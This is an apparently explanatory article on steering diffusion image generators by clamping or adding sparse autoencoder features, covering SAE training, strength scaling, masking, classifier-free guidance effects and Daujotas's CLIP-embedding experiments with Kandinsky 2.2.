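# Steering image generation by setting sparse autoencoder features

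## Image generators, CLIP and sparse autoencoders

Feature steering changes what an image generator draws by changing numbers inside it rather than the words of the prompt. A neural network represents what it is processing as long vectors of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features, and many match something a person can name, such as a breed of dog or a time of day. If an experimenter raises one feature far above its normal level during generation, the picture changes, which gives evidence about what the feature controls.

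In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (June 2024), Daujotas trained an SAE on vectors that describe 1.4 million photographs. Daujotas then took the vector of a neutral template picture, set a single feature to 7.5 times its highest value on the photographs, and used an image generator to draw a new picture from the altered vector. One feature made the new picture show three of the subject, although nobody had typed the word "three". Another turned the subject into an American robin, and another made it look as if someone was holding it. These pictures, one per feature, are called feature icons.

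### From a prompt to a picture

The generators in this literature are diffusion models. Engineers add random noise to images and train a network, the denoiser, to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise and repeats a denoising step, in which the denoiser estimates the noise in the current image and the software subtracts part of that estimate. Kandinsky 2.2 uses 100 steps by default, while SDXL Turbo, a model built for speed, needs one to four.

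In most of these systems, a separate autoencoder first compresses images into a much smaller grid of vectors, called the latent image (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The system does all its denoising on this grid, and the autoencoder then expands the result into pixels.

The prompt comes in through a text encoder, which turns it into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The denoiser reads them by cross-attention, a mechanism that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced into this kind of model. Each position in the latent image produces a query vector $Q$, and each word of the prompt produces a key $K$ and a value $V$:

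$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each image position matches each word, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Each position then receives a weighted mix of the word values, so a patch that is turning into a dog can draw mostly on the word "dog". The first Stable Diffusion models add information about the current step separately, as a timestep vector inside the residual blocks, according to *Generative Models* (2026). Because the text enters the network at identifiable points, the blocks around cross-attention are an obvious place to look for features that control content.

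Left to itself, a denoiser tends to follow the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the denoiser makes one noise prediction with the prompt $y$ and one without it, and the software blends them:

$$\hat\epsilon=\gamma\,\epsilon(z_t,t,y)+(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent image at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the guidance scale. At $\gamma=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\gamma=1$ the model uses the plain prompted prediction. Above 1, the process also moves away from what the model would have generated unprompted, which *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains in terms of the underlying probabilities. Ho and Salimans describe the result as trading diversity for quality. High settings usually lower image quality as well, according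 to Hugging Face's *Kandinsky 2.2* documentation, where the default scale is 4. Guidance runs the denoiser twice per step, so an experimenter steering the model has to decide whether to alter one pass or both. SDXL Turbo runs without guidance by default, so this choice does not arise there.

Denoisers come in two designs. One, the U-Net, shrinks the latent grid in stages, processes it at its lowest resolution, and enlarges it again. Links carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), described in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), has a U-Net three times the size of its predecessors', mainly because it has more attention blocks. It also adds a second text encoder. SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL, with 11 cross-attention blocks at different depths and resolutions.

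A diffusion transformer cuts the latent image into small patches and passes the whole sequence through a long stack of similar layers, with no coarse and fine stages. Experimenters pick a layer by its depth. FLUX is the best-known example in the steering literature. Its prompt vectors share attention layers with the image patches, so there is no separate cross-attention to target. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) worked mainly on SDXL Turbo in *One-Step is Enough*, but used layer 18 when they tried FLUX.

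### Drawing from a CLIP embedding

The three-of-something experiment used a generator with an unusual input. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, each of which outputs a single vector called an embedding. It is trained on batches of captioned images. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. As a result, the embeddings of a photograph of a corgi and the words "a photo of a corgi" point in similar directions.

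If a CLIP image embedding holds most of what matters in a picture, one can try to reconstruct the picture from it. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which describes DALL-E 2, takes this approach. A model called the prior produces an image embedding from a caption, and a separate diffusion decoder turns the embedding into an image. *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues, 2023) combines such a prior with latent diffusion.

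Razzhigaev and colleagues also compared several priors by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones (lower is better). A single linear layer from text embedding to image embedding scored 8.03, compared with 9.86 for their diffusion prior and 25.92 for no prior, though the diffusion prior won on human ratings. A linear map fitted on only 500 pictures of cats was enough to generate an image of an astronaut riding a horse. They took this as a hint that the text and image spaces are related almost linearly. This is encouraging for steering, which works by adding directions together, but it doesn't prove that any one direction has a meaning.

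Unlike the decoders in earlier Kandinsky models, the version 2.2 decoder does not need the text. Hugging Face lists only image embeddings as its conditioning input, plus a negative embedding for guidance. One vector of 1,280 numbers carries all the content that the random noise does not supply. An experimenter can edit that vector once, before the first denoising step, without changing the generator. However, the vector describes the picture as a whole, so an edit cannot be restricted to the left half.

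### Why neurons mix meanings

Turning up a single neuron for a concept such as "three" is not usually a way to steer an image generator, because most concepts have no neuron of their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When a neuron responds to unrelated things like this, it is called polysemanticity.

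The leading explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. The concepts interfere with one another slightly, but the interference is tolerable as long as each input contains only a few of them. A neuron that contributes to dozens of these directions will respond to many unrelated things.

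Superposition may not fully explain why neurons mix meanings, and Bricken and colleagues argue that networks would mix them even without it. Suppose a model has one neuron, either on or off, and must predict which of four equally likely and mutually exclusive outcomes, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts with certainty in a quarter of cases and guesses among three options in the rest, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3\approx 0.8$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the average loss is lower, at $\ln 2\approx 0.7$.

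In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the images that most strongly activate CLIP's own units are also a mixture, whereas SAE features pick out single attributes such as blond hair. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports the same contrast on a benchmark built from a large user study, and finds that sparsity and dictionary size matter most. This gap could be narrower than in language models, though. A commenter on Daujotas's post relayed researcher Gabriel Goh's remark that CLIP's neurons are already surprisingly sparse.

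### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

An SAE looks for the directions instead of the neurons. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and computes $n$ feature activations $z_1,\dots,z_n$, where $n$ is several times $d$ or far more. Then it tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{pre}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\mathbf f_i$$

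The first formula is the encoder, a linear layer followed by a function $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. The second is the decoder. Each $\mathbf f_i$ is a feature's decoder direction, the vector the feature adds when it is on, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a constant baseline. The autoencoder might split an embedding of three robins at dusk into the baseline plus some amount of "robin", some of "three" and some of "dusk". The reconstruction error, $x-\hat x$, is what is left over.

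Good reconstruction is not enough as a training goal. With more features than dimensions, an SAE could copy its input perfectly and separate nothing. Something has to force it to use few features at a time, and the older answer is a penalty on the total activation, the L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and worse reconstruction. Training can also lower the penalty without changing anything else, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf f_i$ to match. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevented this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by multiplying each term of the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

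*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adapted a newer way to enforce sparsity, called TopK, from earlier work. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the SAE is trained on reconstruction error alone. This avoids a side effect of the L1 penalty, which pulls all activations towards zero, even those that should be large. Researchers can also set the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error. In tests by Gao and colleagues, TopK SAEs reconstructed their inputs more accurately than L1 SAEs at equal sparsity, and the difference grew with the size of the SAE. Surkov and colleagues used TopK for SDXL Turbo, where their best SAEs have 5,120 features and keep 160 active at each position of a 16 by 16 grid. The same SAE is applied at every position, so each feature has a map of activations,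 and an experimenter can raise the feature in one region only.

Three numbers describe a finished SAE. L0 is the count of features active at once, on average; in the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, it was below 300 out of as many as 34 million. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1-\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

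where $\bar x$ is the average activation. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)'s baseline of always predicting the average. Templeton and colleagues reached at least 65%, Daujotas 88%.

Explained variance alone is a poor basis for ranking SAEs. It rises when more features may be active, so it means little without L0, which Daujotas did not report, as commenters noted. It also rises with the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature per input and still be useless, because each feature would represent a single point in space rather than a concept. Explained variance also doesn't track visual quality. The 12% of variance that Daujotas's SAE did not explain contained some aesthetic information, and images generated from the reconstruction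 alone looked worse.

Some features are dead, meaning they never become active on the data examined. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from about 2% at one million features to 35% at four million and 65% at 34 million. About 105,000 of Daujotas's 163,840 features were dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies two causes. If the activations are far from zero on average, some features never get a positive input; subtracting the mean fixes this. Under TopK, a few features aligned with the directions of greatest variation can also rank in the top k on every input and keep the others from activating. In Evo 1, a model of DNA, subtracting the mean revived all the features in the first group, but 73% of features stayed dead for the second reason.

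Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training term that uses dead features to reconstruct what the active features miss. Dead features are mostly useless for steering because they have no top images from which to guess a name and no observed maximum to guide the choice of value.

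### Where clamping came from

Setting a unit's value by hand predates SAEs. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier type of generator that turns a random vector into a picture in a single pass. They used a separate model to outline the objects in generated scenes, then looked for units whose active region matched an object's outline. Because a unit might be active where trees appear without helping to produce them, they also set groups of units to zero, or to a fixed value typical of the object, and measured how many of the object's pixels vanished or appeared.

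Switching off 20 of the 512 units in a layer removed most people, curtains and windows from conference rooms, but tables and chairs only shrank. Turning on 20 "door" units at one spot in a church scene produced a door that matched the building's size and style, but only where a door made sense, not in the sky or on a tree. Later layers could evidently suppress the change, and Bau and colleagues could not explain how. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), turned the method into a painting tool that used 20 units per concept, whereas a single SAE feature was enough for "three".

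The word "clamp" came to this field from research on language models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues "pinned" a feature for Arabic script at its highest observed value. A year later, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at 10 times its maximum, the chatbot began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped a feature for errors in code at three times its maximum, it reported an error in a correct program. They counted these results as evidence for their interpretations of the features because they had named each feature solely from the texts in which it was active, then turned it on where it was inactive. Nothing in this procedure guaranteed that the effect would fit the name, and the same reasoning applies to images.

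### Measuring the change in a picture

People can often judge the effect of an intervention by looking at the images, but for thousands of images, studies rely mostly on two automatic measures. One, LPIPS, compares a picture before and after an intervention. It runs both versions through a trained image-recognition network, takes the differences between their activations at several layers, and adds these up with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean more visible change.

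Text-image similarity measures how well an edit achieved the intended change. CLIP embeds the edited image and a description of the goal, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Some studies instead use SigLIP, a related model trained to classify each image-caption pair as a match or not, independently of the other pairs in the batch. Surkov and colleagues plot text-image similarity against LPIPS, since a good edit should bring the image closer to the new description with only a small increase in LPIPS.

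LPIPS does not distinguish wanted changes from damage, so an edit that turns one dog into three will have a high LPIPS distance even if it works cleanly. CLIP similarity is weakest as a test when the intervention is made in a CLIP embedding, because the experimenter is then changing a vector and evaluating the result in much the same space.

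## How a feature is set, and how hard

To raise a feature, the experimenter adds some multiple of its decoder direction to an activation vector inside the model, and generation continues from the result. Most of the practical decisions concern how to calculate that multiple, which parts of the image to apply it to, and how large it can be before the image loses coherence.

### One intervention, step by step

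Write $h$ for the activation vector and $d_i$ for the decoder direction of feature $i$. To clamp feature $k$ to a value $c$, the software does the following:

1. It encodes $h$ into feature activations $z_1,\dots,z_n$.
2. It replaces $z_k$ with $c$ and leaves the other activations alone.
3. It decodes the altered list into a new vector, $\hat h'$.
4. It adds the reconstruction error $h-\hat h$, calculated from the original vector before the edit.
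5. It puts the result in the place of $h$, and the generator continues as usual.

The decoder is just a weighted sum, so $\hat h'$ and the original reconstruction $\hat h$ differ only in the term for feature $k$. Everything else cancels, including the baseline:

$$h'=\hat h'+(h-\hat h)=h+(c-z_k)\,d_k$$

Suppose a layer has three numbers per vector, and its SAE has two features and a baseline of zero. The activation is $h=(2,1,1)$, the decoder directions are $d_1=(1,0,0)$ and $d_2=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$, and the encoder outputs $z=(1.8,\,1.5)$. The reconstruction is $(1.8,\,0.9,\,1.2)$, and the error is $(0.2,\,0.1,\,-0.2)$. Clamping the second feature to 6 and decoding gives $(1.8,\,3.6,\,4.8)$. Adding the error back gives $(2.0,\,3.7,\,4.6)$. The formula gives the same vector by adding $(6-1.5)\,d_2=(0,\,2.7,\,3.6)$ to $h$.

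Leaving out the SAE's reconstruction error lowers the vector's first number from 2.0 to 1.8, even though the second feature does not contribute to that number. This drop comes from passing the vector through an imperfect SAE and would occur even if the experimenter changed nothing.

This side effect is large in real SAEs. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* reports an explained variance of 88%, which means that the error's length is typically about 35% (the square root of 0.12) of the distance from an embedding to the average embedding. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026), an SAE trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 explains only 47% of the variance in the activations, so the ratio is about 73%. Daujotas added the error back to avoid the loss of picture quality caused by leaving it out.

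In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) change a feature in an image encoder's patch vectors, turn the vectors back into a picture with a trained decoder, and compare pictures to find out what the feature means. They add the SAE's reconstruction error (the original vectors minus the SAE's reconstruction of them) back to the edited vectors, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the feature with the SAE's mistakes. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses the same subtraction to steer vision encoders without labels, but amplifies all the active features together instead of changing one.

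Some SAEs take a normalized activation as input, so the change has to be converted back. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of normalization in *D-Scope*, a study of steering in diffusion transformers. If the activation is divided by a constant, they multiply the decoded change by that constant. If each vector is normalized separately, they normalize the edited vector again and then restore the original mean and scale, so the simple formula holds only in the SAE's own coordinates.

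### Clamping, adding and rescaling

Additive steering leaves out the encoder. The experimenter picks an amount $a$ and computes

$$h'=h+a\,d_k$$

This method involves no reconstruction, so there is no error to restore. Surkov and colleagues chose it for SDXL Turbo partly for that reason. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues used it on FLUX.1 in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), and Xu and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

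Rescaling multiplies the feature's existing activation by a factor $g$. With the error restored, as Gu and colleagues do, this gives

$$h'=h+(g-1)\,z_k\,d_k$$

Multiplying $z_k$ by 1 changes nothing, and no factor has any effect where the feature is off, because $z_k$ is zero there. Rescaling can deepen the stripes on a tiger, but it can't add stripes to a cat if the stripe feature is off. It is therefore useful for studying what a feature contributes to an image that already has it, and Surkov and colleagues use it this way to make before-and-after images.

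The toy SAE shows how the three edits differ. In the last column the activation is $(2,0,0)$, and the encoder gives the second feature a value of zero.

| Edit to feature 2 | Vector added | Result when the feature is at 1.5 | Result when the feature is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 6 | $(6-z_2)\,d_2$ | $(2,\,3.7,\,4.6)$ | $(2,\,3.6,\,4.8)$ |
| Add 6 | $6\,d_2$ | $(2,\,4.6,\,5.8)$ | $(2,\,3.6,\,4.8)$ |
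| Rescale by 4 | $3\,z_2\,d_2$ | $(2,\,3.7,\,4.6)$ | $(2,\,0,\,0)$ |

Clamping and adding are therefore the same operation where the feature starts at zero, but they differ where it is already active. Across a grid of image positions, clamping gives the feature the same value everywhere and erases its natural pattern, while adding raises the whole pattern by a constant. If edits at early denoising steps have made the feature more active by step 10, a clamp adds less at that step, while an additive edit adds the same amount as before.

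The only direct comparison of clamping and plain addition comes from language models. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tested addition against clamping a feature to a multiple of its maximum, with the autoencoder's reconstruction error added back. Clamping did worse on average, though it did much better in a 9-billion-parameter model than in a 2-billion-parameter one. A variant that clamped only when the feature was below the target, and so never lowered it, made no significant difference. Clamping's worse average is hard to explain from the formulas, since the two methods make the same edit wherever the feature is off. Both are therefore worth testing in an image generator, though there isn't much reason to expect the same ranking.

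### Choosing the strength

Feature activations have no common scale, so a value of 6 may be very large for one feature and ordinary for another. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways.

The approach originally called "clamping" sets a feature to a multiple of its largest activation on a dataset, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration and Daujotas's feature icons. The multiple can vary by feature. Templeton and colleagues used 5 times the maximum, half the bridge's setting, for a feature that responds to trains, tunnels and other transit infrastructure. Scaling by the maximum adjusts for some features having higher activations than others, but the maximum comes from a single extreme example and can change with the dataset. A multiple that suits most features can also be wrong for some. At 7.5 times the maximum, some of Daujotas's icons stayed very close to the plain template,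 and their features tended to represent things like text or fine compression artifacts.

An average is less sensitive to one odd image. When Surkov and colleagues turn on a single feature with an empty prompt, they start from its mean activation over the cases where it is active, $\mu_k$, measured on a sample of 50,000 examples. They replace the whole update that a block would have made with

$$\gamma'\,K\,\mu_k\,d_k$$

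where $K$ is the number of features the SAE normally keeps active and $\gamma'$ is an adjustable factor, usually 1. Multiplying by $K$ is meant to compensate for switching off all the other features. It probably overcompensates. Ten equally active features at right angles to one another add up to a vector about 3.2 times as long as one of them (the square root of 10), whereas this rule makes the single feature 10 times as long.

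A fixed constant is simpler. In the painting tool that Surkov and colleagues built, the user chooses a number $\alpha$, and the software adds $\alpha\,d_k$. Their decoder directions all have length 1, so $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector. But the same $\alpha$ can have a weak effect in one layer and an overwhelming effect in another, because activations differ in size between layers. In FLUX, for example, they found that layer 18 has larger activations than other layers.

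Xu and colleagues get around this by setting the strength relative to the typical length of an activation at the same layer and denoising step:

$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u_k$$

Here $p$ is a position in the image, $t$ is the step, and $\hat u_k$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1. $M_p$ is 1 where the edit applies and 0 elsewhere. $R(t)$ is the root mean square length of the activations, taken over every position in 200 images generated without any edit. Its values are measured once per generator and reused for every feature. A strength of $\rho=0.15$ means that the added vector is 15% as long as a typical activation, whatever the layer or step.

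They tested ten values of $\rho$ from 0.05 to 1.50. If the direction is at right angles to an activation of typical length, a $\rho$ of 0.15 lengthens the activation by about 1%, 0.30 by about 4%, and 1.50 by about 80%. The clamp in the toy example added a vector of length 4.5 to one of length 2.45. If 2.45 were the typical length, $\rho$ would be 1.84, above the highest value they tested.

Yeung and colleagues instead measure strength in standard deviations of the activations, and test values up to 1.5. This measure isn't interchangeable with $\rho$, because activations often have a large component that is the same for every image and makes every vector long. In such a layer, a small fraction of the length can be a large fraction of the normal variation.

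The strength can also be a share of a fixed total. For features that describe a whole image, Gu and colleagues set the combined size of the edit as a fraction of the combined size of all the patch vectors, then divide it among the selected patches, so selecting fewer patches means a stronger edit to each. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the strength of the edit at one position doesn't depend on how many other positions are edited.

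### Restricting the edit to part of the picture

An experimenter can edit a denoiser's activations at only some image positions, called the mask. Surkov and colleagues let the user paint the mask by hand. Xu and colleagues first generate the picture without an edit and use a segmentation model, SAM 3, to outline the target object, such as a dress. They then generate the picture again from the same prompt and noise, applying the edit only inside the outline.

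Gu and colleagues derive the mask from the feature's activations. They rank the patches by how active the feature is in each and keep the smallest set that accounts for 80% of its total activation, with a minimum of four patches. This suits rescaling, which has no effect where the feature is inactive, but it can't indicate where to put something new.

A mask can be no finer than the grid it is applied to. Yeung and colleagues worked on an 8 by 8 grid in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where each cell covers a sixty-fourth of the picture. In six of their 296 test cases, the object's mask vanished when they shrank it to this grid, so they could not edit those images. The two one-step generators that Xu and colleagues used, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, have finer grids of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64.

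A mask does not confine the effect either. It controls where the vector goes in, but later attention layers mix information between positions, so a change to the dress can reach the wall behind it. Xu and colleagues measure this spill with LPIPS-out, the average LPIPS difference outside the mask after widening it by 12 pixels to exclude changes at the object's edge. At the strength that best matched the request in each case, the score was about 0.05 to 0.06 on Nitro-1-PixArt and 0.15 to 0.18 on SANA-Sprint, depending on the SAE and on how they chose the feature. A dense direction, computed from the difference between the original picture's activations and those of a picture that already showed the target, scored 0.06 and 0.15 respectively. The spill therefore seems to depend more on the generator than on the use of SAE features.

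### Correcting for classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, and an edit made in both passes mostly drops out of that difference. Suppose the edit shifts each noise prediction by the same amount $\delta$. With guidance scale $\gamma$, the blended prediction shifts by

$$\gamma\delta+(1-\gamma)\delta=\delta$$

If the edit is in the prompted pass only, the shift is $\gamma\delta$. If the experimenter adds the feature in the prompted pass and subtracts it in the unprompted one, it is

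$$\gamma\delta-(1-\gamma)\delta=(2\gamma-1)\delta$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the three options give shifts of $\delta$, $7.5\,\delta$ and $14\,\delta$. The real effects won't follow these ratios exactly, because the denoiser is nonlinear and the two passes respond differently. But the ordering matches what Surkov and colleagues saw in SDXL. When they added a tiger-texture feature to both passes at double strength, no tiger texture appeared. Adding it to the prompted pass alone worked at half that strength. Adding it to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the unprompted pass worked best, judging by the example pictures.

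Surkov and colleagues describe the two edits in the failed version as inhibiting each other. Going by the arithmetic, though, the edit seems to survive but is too weak to show, because guidance amplifies the prompt and not the feature. Yeung and colleagues edit only the prompted pass, at a guidance scale of 7.5. The same added vector can have an effect several times larger under one arrangement than under another, which is another reason strengths from different studies are hard to compare.

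### What too much strength costs

In the toy example, clamping lengthened the activation from 2.45 to 6.23 and turned it by about 36 degrees. A generator's later layers are trained on the vectors that earlier layers normally produce. Training doesn't determine how they handle a vector stretched to two and a half times its original length, so the result may be a stronger version of the concept, a distorted picture or no sensible picture.

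Reports differ on how soon this happens, even for a single system. Daujotas reported that one feature could be set far above its usual value without noticeable loss of quality. A reader who tried the public demo wrote that steering with features tends to push the model "way out of distribution" and break its skill. Both may be right, because the reader had stacked some 15 to 20 features, each first tested at high magnitude, and the total displacement grows with the number of edits. For example, sixteen edits of equal size at right angles to one another move the vector four times as far as one edit.

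Steering can also damage the image well before the vector is abnormally long. In one example, Xu and colleagues use a single feature to make a dress red, which their method selects by matching the request to image patches. Raising $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 did not make the dress match "red dress" any better, but it nearly doubled LPIPS-out. Even at 0.30, the added vector is less than a third as long as a typical activation. Presumably the dress at 0.15 was already about as red as the scoring model could detect.

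That example covers one feature and one picture, and the point where more strength stops helping will vary. In tests by Yeung and colleagues, more strength still helped. They steered images towards a new prompt at several strengths and estimated the gain in CLIP similarity at fixed levels of overall change, measured by LPIPS. With their main SAE, the gain was 0.184 at an LPIPS of 0.15 and 0.337 at an LPIPS of 0.25, so it rose slightly faster than the distortion. However, they measured LPIPS over the whole image, so the distortion includes the requested change.

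Language models show a similar trade-off, though it doesn't always grow steadily with strength. In *AxBench*, clamping a feature made the text more about the concept but worse at following the user's instructions, and small strengths had much the same effect as large ones. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with a different landmark, found only a narrow range of useful strengths. The best was about half the length of a typical activation in the layer, more than three times the strength that was enough for the red dress, so the figure probably doesn't apply to image generators.

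In practice, experimenters generate the same picture at several strengths and choose one. Xu and colleagues try all ten values of $\rho$ for every test case and report the result that best matches the request, as scored by SigLIP 2, using LPIPS-out only to break ties. The reported gain is therefore the best of ten attempts. The reported spill comes from that same attempt, even if a weaker edit would have matched the request almost as well with much less spill. A user who fixes one strength in advance should expect smaller gains, though not necessarily more spill.

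## Clamping features in a CLIP image embedding

The simplest place to clamp a feature is the image embedding that Kandinsky 2.2 takes as input. Gytis Daujotas published two studies of such edits on the forum LessWrong in summer 2024. Both are informal, and most of their evidence is pictures, but *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* credits Daujotas with showing that SAE features from CLIP can modify generated images.

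### Two autoencoders for the same kind of vector

LessWrong user hugofry had trained an SAE on a CLIP vision transformer using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Dog features in that SAE tended to mix many breeds. Daujotas also used ImageNet, but trained an SAE on the one CLIP vector that an image generator can take as input, so that generating an image would test a guess about what a feature represents.

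The SAE from June 2024 had features for individual dog breeds, times of day and emotions, and for less tangible things such as pairs, organizations and political activity. But many of the most active features represented image borders, compression artifacts and small differences in light or shadow.

Daujotas (2024), in *Case Study*, followed this up in August with a smaller dictionary and more varied pictures from LAION-2B, the collection of captioned web images that the CLIP model was trained on. The weights of both SAEs are on Hugging Face.

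| | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.4 million (ImageNet) | 5 million (LAION-2B) |
| Numbers per embedding | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Features in the dictionary | 163,840 | 81,920 |
| Live features | about 58,000 | 60,620 |
| Active features per image | not reported | about 60 |
| Explained variance | 88% | 65% |
| Strength used for icons | 7.5 times the feature's maximum | a constant between 20 and 150 |

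The June SAE had about nine training images per dictionary entry, and the August SAE had 61. This fits Daujotas's suspicion that the June SAE was trained on too few images, which would also help explain its many dead features. The August dictionary had half as many entries but slightly more live ones.

The two explained variance figures describe different images, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the August SAE is worse. Daujotas attributes the fall to the greater variety of LAION. Sparsity could also explain part of it, but there is no way to tell how much without an L0 for the June SAE. Lacking a good measure of interpretability, Daujotas chose the August SAE by training several SAEs and comparing samples of the images their features produced, rather than by explained variance.

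### Fewer broad features or many narrow ones

Those comparisons showed a trade-off. An SAE that uses very few features per image tends to learn generic ones, such as a single feature for cats, while an SAE that uses more learns several cat features, each for some nuance of the animal. The narrow features reconstruct the picture better, but they are awkward to steer with because the user has to find and move several similar features to change the cat.

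Adding the reconstruction error back doesn't let an experimenter edit details that the SAE's features miss. Suppose a very sparse SAE describes a photograph of a tabby with one "cat" feature, and the tabby's markings end up in the error. If the experimenter turns "cat" down and "dog" up, then adds the error back, the vector still contains the markings, and no feature can remove them. At 65% explained variance, the error is typically about 59% as long as the distance from an embedding to the average embedding, so the experimenter can't edit a good deal of each picture through the features.

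Daujotas kept the narrow features and used k-means clustering to group related ones, so that a user can adjust each group as a unit. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the conflict between sparsity and reconstruction to how people train SAEs. It proposes a Matryoshka SAE, which learns a hierarchy of features from coarse to fine.

### Feature icons and their ratings

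The photographs that activate a feature most strongly leave its meaning ambiguous, because they have many things in common. Photographs of something being held, for instance, usually also show hands and small objects. Daujotas used icons to separate a feature from whatever happens to appear with it, because every icon starts from the same neutral template. Icons are also quick to compare side by side.

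In the June study, a human rater judged that 88% of Daujotas's random sample of 200 icons clearly displayed the intervention. Sampling error alone puts the range at about 83% to 92%. The sample presumably came from the live features, because a dead feature has a maximum of zero, and multiplying that by 7.5 leaves the template unchanged. If so, about 48,000 to 53,000 features have an effect that this rater would recognize.

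The sample is large enough, but only one person rated it, so the results can't show whether a second rater would agree. Daujotas also does not report whether the rater had already seen the feature's photographs or its label. Someone who expects a robin will find one more easily than someone who has to work out what has changed. The study did not include icons made from random directions, which would show how often a rater finds meaning in an arbitrary change. In a stricter test, the rater would see an icon and choose the matching set of photographs from several.

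Daujotas also had Gemini, Google's language model, name each feature from some of its top photographs, the template and the icon. The rater called 63% of a random sample of 200 labels good or great (56% to 69% allowing for sampling error). Apparently a fair number of features have a visible effect that is hard to name. Because Gemini was given the icon, a label that matches it is not independent evidence of what the feature means.

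Some labels were plainly bad. Gemini had labelled one feature "Harmful stereotypes", but a reader found that it seemed to respond to casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses. People mislabel things too. Daujotas had called a big cat in the demo a tiger, and a reader of the August study pointed out that it was a leopard. The pictures generated from its features were spotted or all black, never striped.

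Daujotas concluded that features whose icons stayed close to the template, such as text features, were not meaningful to intervene on. The generator may be part of the reason. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* reports that DALL-E 2, which also generates images from CLIP embeddings, struggles to produce coherent text, and suggests that the embedding may not precisely encode spelling. This explains why a text feature would not produce a readable sign, but not why it didn't produce even garbled text. The 7.5-fold setting may have been too weak for these features, and Daujotas reports no test at higher values.

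In the August study, Daujotas instead scaled the template's own features down to a fifth of their normal activations, so that the feature under study would override them more easily, and set that feature to a constant. Values from 20 to 150 worked well in Kandinsky 2.2. Daujotas chose these numbers by trial and error to make the icons easy to read at a glance. The August icons therefore show a feature's effect when the template's features are weak, which may be stronger than its effect in an ordinary photograph.

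### Editing whole photographs

Daujotas built a public demo in which users could adjust the features of any photograph. They could change the time of day or the number of subjects, add something new, or move the subject of one photograph into another. They could also transfer the difference between two photographs to a third. According to Daujotas, people with little training learned to make such edits, and hundreds of edits could be stacked on one picture. These reports come from informal tests, and Daujotas did not report how many edits failed.

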